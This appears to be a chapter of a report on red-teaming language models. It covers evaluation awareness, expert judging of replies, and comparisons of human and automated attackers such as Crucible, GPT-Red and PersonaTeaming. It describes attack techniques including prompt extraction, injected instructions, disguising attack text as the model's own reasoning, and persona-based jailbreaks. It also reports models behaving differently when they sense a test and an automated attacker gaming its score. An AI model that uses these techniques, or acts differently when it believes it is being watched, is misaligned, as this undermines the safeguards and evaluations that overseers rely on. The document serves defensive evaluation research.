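Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings. They compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

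The models' written reasoning suggests why. Depending on the model, it mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases but only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they guessed that the aim was to resist malicious instructions, presumably because a model that takes a genuine warning for a trick will try to ignore it. The test therefore partly measured how well the models guessed its purpose. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

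A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have noticed, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer compares how often its model mentions being tested in evaluations and in real use. Looking inside the model can help detect this. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal signs that a model thought it was being tested in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real Claude.ai conversations whose users had agreed to share them.

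In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple program to separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six models, and it did better than chance on all six. The models therefore contain information about the difference, but that information may not affect their replies. Weakening the relevant features and watching what changes, as Anthropic did, gives better evidence that recognition affects behaviour.

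Most of this research concerns automated tests, which often contain clues that the model is being tested, such as fake tools with inconsistent results. Someone testing by hand in an ordinary chat page has the advantage of being able to avoid those clues. But she may create others by not behaving like a real customer, for example by complaining about boots, then invoking a dead grandmother, then demanding the system prompt.

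Testers can write more like real users, and developers can compare a model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in similar conversations after release, but neither method guarantees that the model hasn't noticed it is being tested. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a warning in Anthropic's 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. One leading model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable to an outside evaluator. The evaluator sensibly declined to assess whether the model was misaligned, which was more informative than giving it a pass.

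### Replies the tester can't judge

Sometimes the failure is on the screen, but the tester doesn't recognise it. Crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 study may not have known enough chemistry to judge the instructions they obtained. Similarly, a smooth, sympathetic answer to someone losing touch with reality can look excellent to a tester with no clinical training.

In the 30-day study by Sterna and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.1 Instant recognised the user's condition and responded warmly, but never suggested that he take a break from talking to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the problem on the third day and gave that advice on 28 of the 30 days. The researchers regard both patterns as potentially harmful because GPT-5.1 acted as though its own help were enough, while Haiku 4.5 treated the user as a patient too soon and pushed him away. A lay tester might instead prefer GPT-5.1 for its kindness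 or Haiku 4.5 for its caution.

Specialists can disagree as well. Four trained psychology students rated the replies using criteria written by a clinical psychologist. At first they agreed poorly on whether a model had told the user to stop talking to it and seek professional help, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.17. The researchers then separated recommending professional help at all from explicitly recommending that the user limit or stop using the chatbot. On a sample of the flagged replies, two raters agreed about the explicit recommendation 95.3% of the time. The original disagreement came largely from a vague question, which more expertise wouldn't have fixed.

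A tester who doesn't know what dose is safe can't recognize an unsafe one, even if the question clearly defines "unsafe dose." Asking another language model to judge doesn't reliably solve this. Nicholls and colleagues cite earlier research that found such judges overrate replies and miss failures that human experts notice.

It is often cheapest to have ordinary testers hold the conversations and specialists read the transcripts. This works if the tester only has to get the model to produce the dangerous reply. But if the tester has to recognise a small medical error in one reply to know what to ask next, a specialist needs to hold the conversation, because one who only reads the transcript later can identify the error but can't ask the follow-up question.

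## How do people compare with automated attackers, and how can the two work together?

A specialist can hold only a few conversations an hour, so developers have long wanted to automate some of the attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) showed how one model could test another. The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters.

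### One model attacks another

One way to automate red-teaming is to have one model write messages to the target and a classifier flag the bad replies. Perez and colleagues used Gopher to attack a chatbot based on the same model. They gave Gopher the heading of a list of questions to ask someone and sampled from it until they had half a million different questions. The chatbot answered them, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive remarks flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7%.

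The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, some of which may not be offensive. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of the harmless replies, nearly 5,000 of the 18,444 would be false alarms. People can check the flagged replies and discard these. The failures that the classifier missed are a worse problem, because they are among more than 480,000 replies that nobody will read. The researchers could have set the classifier to flag more replies, but it would then have raised more false alarms.

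Perez and colleagues also trained the attacker, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. The most aggressive version succeeded more than 40% of the time. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it had learned to ask what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, a question the chatbot answered badly. The 40% success rate is much higher than 3.7%, but most of it came from one weakness that the attacker exploited repeatedly.

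A less aggressive version of the attacker wrote questions that drew offensive replies about as often as people's questions did and were about as varied. The human questions were 2,598 opening questions that paid workers had written for the Bot Adversarial Dialogue dataset. The comparison is a little unfair to the workers, who wrote their questions to provoke other chatbots and never saw Gopher's replies.

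About 36% of the workers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the untrained attacker's and at most 19% of the trained attackers'. The automated attackers were therefore better at showing how the chatbot might insult someone who asked an innocent question. Perez and colleagues concluded that people and automated attackers find different failures and that developers should use both.

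### The Crucible figures

Mulla and colleagues made a much larger comparison using logs from Crucible, the competition website. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a secret in its system prompt, and treated each user's work on one challenge as a single effort. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of automated efforts and 47.6% of manual ones.

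The researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and sells red-teaming tools. The company benefits if automation looks good, so the comparison deserves a careful check, and the paper includes enough detail for one.

The biggest problem with this comparison is that users chose their own method. Someone who writes a program to attack a challenge probably knows and cares more than a visitor who types a few messages and leaves. Crucible had many such visitors. The median user made 18 attempts in total, and 41% of users never solved anything. Only 347 of roughly 6,600 efforts, or 5.2%, involved automation.

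Users' choice of which challenges to automate doesn't seem to explain the gap. The paper lists the manual success rate for each challenge. If manual users had spread their efforts over the challenges in the same proportions as automated users, about 48% would have succeeded, almost exactly their actual success rate. That leaves some mixture of better users, greater persistence and the benefit of automation itself.

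Persistence is especially hard to separate from automation because the researchers partly used message counts to identify automated sessions. They divided the logs into sessions, starting a new one whenever a user paused for more than five minutes. They labelled a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 messages, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer. They then trained a classifier on these labels to help with the sessions in between, and the number of messages was its strongest predictor. Two language models then read the sessions that the classifier flagged as suspicious.

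Sessions labelled automated averaged 472.5 attempts, while those labelled manual averaged 8. Anyone who gave up after five messages counted as a manual failure. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether software attacks better or people who try hundreds of times succeed more often than people who try eight.

The language models weren't very consistent judges either. Claude 3.7 classified 580 sessions as automated, and GPT-4o classified 881. The researchers say they counted a session as automated if either model did, but their total is 868, lower than GPT-4o's count alone.

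Of the 347 efforts counted as automated, 187 combined manual and automated sessions. Classifying these mixed efforts as automated credits automation with anything the person had already worked out by hand, but it doesn't create the gap between automated and manual success rates. Purely automated efforts succeeded 76.9% of the time and mixed ones 63.1%. Moving every mixed effort into the manual group would raise that group's success rate only from 47.6% to about 48%.

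Many users probably write a program only after failing by hand, so the mixed group may contain many of the hard cases. For that reason, these figures also don't show that software does better without a person.

Successful manual efforts were often faster than automated ones. Mulla and colleagues report a median of 1.5 minutes for manual solutions and 11.6 minutes for automated ones. They describe this as 5.2 times faster, although the medians differ by a factor of nearly eight. Most of the difference could be a selection effect, as they acknowledge, since someone who solves a challenge in 90 seconds has no reason to write a program for it.

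Two sessions from the paper illustrate what each method is good at. In one, a user had to extract a secret that the model was instructed to protect. On the twelfth try, the user presented the request as part of a guessing game, and the model revealed the secret. In the other, a program tried to get a chatbot to reveal a protected database table. Its first 613 wordings of the request failed, and the 614th worked. Few people would have tried the same idea that many times.

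The chatbot's last reply in the automated session refused the request but then printed the contents of the table. A judge that looked only for a refusal would have recorded a failed attack. Crucible recorded a success because each challenge has an exact secret to find. Having an exact secret suits software well, since a program can send thousands of messages and immediately check which one worked. The shoe shop could test for leaked passwords in the same way, but it would have no exact answer to look for when testing for fawning.

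### The hardest challenge

On the hardest challenge, only 0.03% of attempts succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, a user who made 18 attempts would have about a 0.5% chance of solving it (1 − 0.9997¹⁸). The user would need about 2,300 attempts for an even chance. That would take a person 16 hours at 144 turns an hour, or just under an hour for a program that sends 40 messages a minute.

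This is the best argument for automation, but the calculation treats attempts as independent, and in a real attack they aren't. The 0.03% is an average over 55,201 attempts, some by users who were close to a solution and others by users who were repeating a hopeless idea. A person who learns something from each reply may have a much better chance on the eighteenth attempt than on the first. A program that keeps varying a bad idea could send 10,000 messages without succeeding.

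The results on this challenge suggest that making many attempts isn't enough. By the formula, an average automated session of about 470 attempts would have a 13% chance of success, but automated efforts solved the challenge only 6% of the time, compared with 4% for manual ones. Only about 5% of the 311 people who tried it used automation, so that 6% is probably one success among about sixteen users. That is far too few to rank the methods, but there is no sign that automation had a large advantage on the problem where many attempts should have helped most.

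### People and software on the same tasks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a fair comparison by giving people and software some of the same tasks. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

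The shared tasks were prompt injections, in which the attacker plants instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make it do something other than what its user asked. This differs from chatting with the target, but the attacker can still revise the instructions after seeing what the agent does.

People and software both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. In the automated attack, one language model rewrote a pool of earlier attempts and a second scored the results from 1 to 10. The software kept promising versions for the next round and could query the target up to 800 times. The human attackers came from an online contest with more than 500 participants and a first prize of $8,000.

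| Attacker | Share of the 29 combinations broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |
| The other two participants who tried all 29 | Less than 69% |

The top row is very weak evidence of how good people are individually, because it counts a success if any participant succeeded. If 100 people attack a target and each has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one will succeed more than 99% of the time. The software had only one run at each combination, and Nasr and colleagues think it would have done much better with several, since its results varied a lot from run to run.

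It is fairer to compare the software with the best individual, who beat it by about two combinations out of 29. But the researchers chose that person after seeing the results, and only three people had tried all 29 combinations. A developer who hires one tester at random is unlikely to get someone as good as the best of 500.

Nasr and colleagues give several other reasons why the two are hard to compare. Open contests attract many beginners, so the average participant's results understate what a skilled attacker can do. Each attempt also takes a person far longer than a program, so comparing the number of attempts needed for a first success is misleading. Participants also put more effort into some combinations than others, while the software treated them all alike.

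The contest's figures show how misleading a success rate per attempt can be. Against one version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded when the model had no defence and 23.8% succeeded when a filter called PromptGuard protected it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The contest rewarded the shortest successful attack, so participants who had already succeeded probably kept submitting shorter versions, and each of these counted as another success.

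Automated attackers can also produce misleading scores. In one experiment, the attacker had to make a model output a particular phrase. It learned to raise its score by repeating the phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. The higher score therefore showed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues had to read the successful attacks to check that they were real.

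They concluded that developers couldn't yet rely entirely on automated attacks. This agrees with Scale AI's study of multi-turn attacks, where people also beat software, though the two worked under unequal conditions. Attacking software has improved since both studies.

### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it said was much more successful than people. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red* how the company built it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, one of its own models, to attack a group of other models while those models learned to defend themselves. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid attack that worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks to keep earning rewards.

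GPT-Red works much like a person at a chat window, drafting a message, sending it to the target, reading the response and revising the draft. The researchers tested whether this kind of revision helps by using another internal model, which they instructed to attack but didn't train for the task. For the same number of messages, revising in response to the target succeeded more often than making separate attempts, and the advantage was largest when the attacker could send many messages. Reading the target's responses therefore helps automated attackers as well as people.

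When the researchers trained the attacker against a single defender, it often settled on one narrow kind of attack, the same problem Perez and colleagues had with "invisible". Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses made its attacks more varied, because an attack that worked on one model often failed on another.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement of the system, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios in a replica of an earlier prompt-injection contest, while people succeeded in 13%. Both attacked GPT-5.1.

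This is a large gap, and the scenarios were different from those in GPT-Red's training. But OpenAI took the human attacks from a contest that had already ended, rather than having people compete against GPT-Red under equal conditions, and people and GPT-Red may have had different numbers of tries. According to Wallace and colleagues, the ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it couldn't test its attack on the target first, and much better when it could. So a good part of GPT-Red's lead may come from being able to test its attacks on the target.

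The 13% seems to be the average success rate of individual human attacks, because the paper compares it with a single attack by GPT-5.5. If so, it isn't comparable to the 100% in Nasr and colleagues' contest, which pooled everyone's attempts. Many people whose attacks each succeed 13% of the time could still break nearly every scenario between them.

Wallace and colleagues write in a footnote that the result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it hasn't explored, and that it has had less training on attacks that take several turns. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that GPT-Red isn't good at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers would find easy. Its success at planting text in emails and web pages therefore doesn't show that it could replace the tester who talked the shoe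 shop's chatbot into a refund.

A test on a real product is more impressive. Andon Labs, a company that studies how well agents do practical jobs, had put an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of it and then attacked the real one. It got the machine's agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. The attacks worked outside the laboratory's own tests, though this was only one system and most outside attackers wouldn't have a simulation to practise on.

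Outsiders have confirmed less than the coverage might suggest. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's results looked "very promising", but she hadn't tested the system. OpenAI understandably isn't releasing GPT-Red because criminals could use it, but this also makes it hard for anyone else to repeat the comparison with people.

One of GPT-Red's discoveries has better outside evidence. OpenAI said GPT-Red had found a new kind of attack, which disguises the attacker's text as the target's own earlier reasoning. After the article came out, a team unconnected to OpenAI told the magazine that it had found a very similar attack at around the same time, as part of a winning entry in a contest OpenAI had organised. OpenAI says GPT-Red found the attack first, and has since acknowledged the other team's work in its paper. The team's finding supports OpenAI's claim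 that the weakness is real, and shows that people could also find what was perhaps GPT-Red's most striking attack.

OpenAI mainly wanted to make its own models harder to attack, so it used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on only 0.05% of the attacks that GPT-Red enters directly into a conversation. That number is hard to interpret because the model had trained against the same attacker. On attacks and tasks kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set. These results are much less reassuring, but they are better estimates of how the model would do against an unfamiliar attacker.

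GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the old contest, but the people who wrote them never had a chance to adapt to this model. OpenAI's replay of GAO's messages on GPT-6 Astra had the same weakness.

### Software that suggests edits

Some tools speed up human attackers instead of replacing them. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to block story continuations in which somebody gets hurt. They then paid contractors to write passages that described an injury but got past the classifier.

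Their tool highlighted the words in a contractor's passage that mattered most to the classifier and suggested replacements, and the contractor chose which to accept. The classifier's score showed whether the passage had got through, but people had to judge whether it still described an injury, because the easiest way to get a violent passage past the classifier is to remove the violence.

The researchers measured how long it took to find one failure:

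| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the contractors' attacks | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After that training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The tool cut the time needed to find a failure by about a third before the training and about two-fifths after it, so it stayed useful as failures became harder to find. The training roughly doubled the time needed with or without the tool, so the classifier had improved, but a contractor could still beat it in under half an hour.

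Time per failure is also a fairer way to compare methods than the success rates from Crucible, because it puts a slow method that succeeds often on the same scale as a fast one that succeeds rarely. It leaves out the work of building the tool, and it doesn't show whether the failures differ.

### Software that suggests tests

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduces AdaTest, which gives the software a larger role. The person starts with a few test messages. A language model proposes more of the same kind, and the software runs them on the target and lists the likely failures first. The person decides which are real failures and sorts them into topics. The language model then uses those choices to propose the next batch.

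A tester at the shoe shop might start with three questions about late deliveries and use a language model to turn them into a hundred. She would need to read only the most promising ones. But she risks drifting toward the kinds of questions the model is good at generating. If it never generates one about shoes for people with diabetes, she may not think of one herself.

In 2023, Rastogi and colleagues presented AdaTest++, which is designed to give the person more control. It lets her describe the kind of test she wants in her own words, so she can ask for questions about medical needs without first writing examples. She still chooses which suggestions to keep and judges the results.

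### Personas

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) address a different problem with automated attackers, which usually work through a list of risks and a list of styles with no description of who is asking. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, added personas, short descriptions of imagined users such as a political strategist or a stay-at-home mother.

The first test of personas used no human testers. Software rewrote harmful HarmBench requests from each persona's point of view and sent them to six models. Without personas, 15.3% of the attacks succeeded on average. The best single persona, a man who rewrites history for political ends, raised this to 25.7%, but the attacks became more alike. When the software created a suitable expert persona for each request, the rate was 22.3% and the attacks were slightly more varied than without personas.

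Personas of ordinary users made less difference to the success rate. The two fixed ones, the mother and a yoga teacher, lowered it slightly. Software that invented ordinary users produced the most varied attacks, with a success rate of 16.0%. An organiser who looked only at the success rate would discard these personas, although they may be a better guide to what real customers will encounter. GPT-4o both rewrote the requests and judged the replies, so the researchers should ideally have checked its judgements against people's.

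The researchers then built a web page, PersonaTeaming Playground, that lets a person take part. The tester writes a persona in her own words and chooses some requests to start from. The software proposes rewritten versions, and she decides what to pursue. She can edit the rewrites, ask for more suggestions, or go back and change the persona.

Eleven people who test AI systems for a living tried the software. They spent about ten minutes changing requests by hand, ten with a tool that offered a menu of risks and attack styles, and thirty with personas. All of them said the personas they had written led to attacks they wouldn't have thought of. One persona, for instance, was a product designer. The software had the designer complain about time wasted on making products accessible to disabled people, and the resulting request got a harmful reply.

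The software's suggestions seem to have served mainly as a source of ideas. Participants still edited by hand more than they did anything else in the persona session, and hand editing made up about a third of all activity in the study. One participant said that some of the suggestions weren't necessarily things they would do or say, but were "plausible and useful for jailbreaking purposes".

The study is weaker evidence that people find more failures with the tool. Everyone used the three methods in the same order, so participants had twenty minutes of practice before they reached the personas. They also had three times as long to use the personas. A better test would vary the order, allow equal time for each method and have someone else count the distinct failures.

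Writing as an invented character may help protect testers, though this was an incidental finding. All but one of the participants wrote at least one persona about themselves, and participants were more reluctant to push toward harmful material when they wrote as "I". "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back," one said. An invented character gave them some distance, which might have helped the South Korean students who spent 45 minutes getting chatbots to insult people like them. However, a tester who uses a character may also leave out the experience that made her worth recruiting.

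### Handing over the attack

People can also come up with an attack and have software look for every variation of it, as OpenAI sometimes does with GPT-Red, according to MIT Technology Review. The software does the repetitive work, starting from an idea it might not have found on its own.

Dreadnode went further in 2026 with a system in which the operator only states a goal, and software chooses and runs the attacks. This could greatly help a small company where nobody knows how to write attacks. But the operator no longer reads each reply before the next message goes out, so this is automated red-teaming directed by a person. She is unlikely to notice a strange reply unrelated to her goal. The testers who felt that something was wrong with GPT-4o in 2025 hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy.

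As software does more of the testing, the results depend more on the judge that evaluates the replies. Suppose the shoe shop's tester finds the refund failure by hand, and software turns her conversation into 10,000 variations. A classifier flags 100 of the replies as promises of a refund. She can read all 100 in an afternoon and remove the false alarms, but she won't see any promises that the classifier missed.

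To check for those, she should also read a random sample of the 9,900 replies that the classifier passed. If she reads 300 and finds no promises, then by the rule of three, up to 1% of the passed replies could still contain one. That would be about 99 missed failures, as many as the classifier found. She would have to read 3,000 to lower the limit to about ten.
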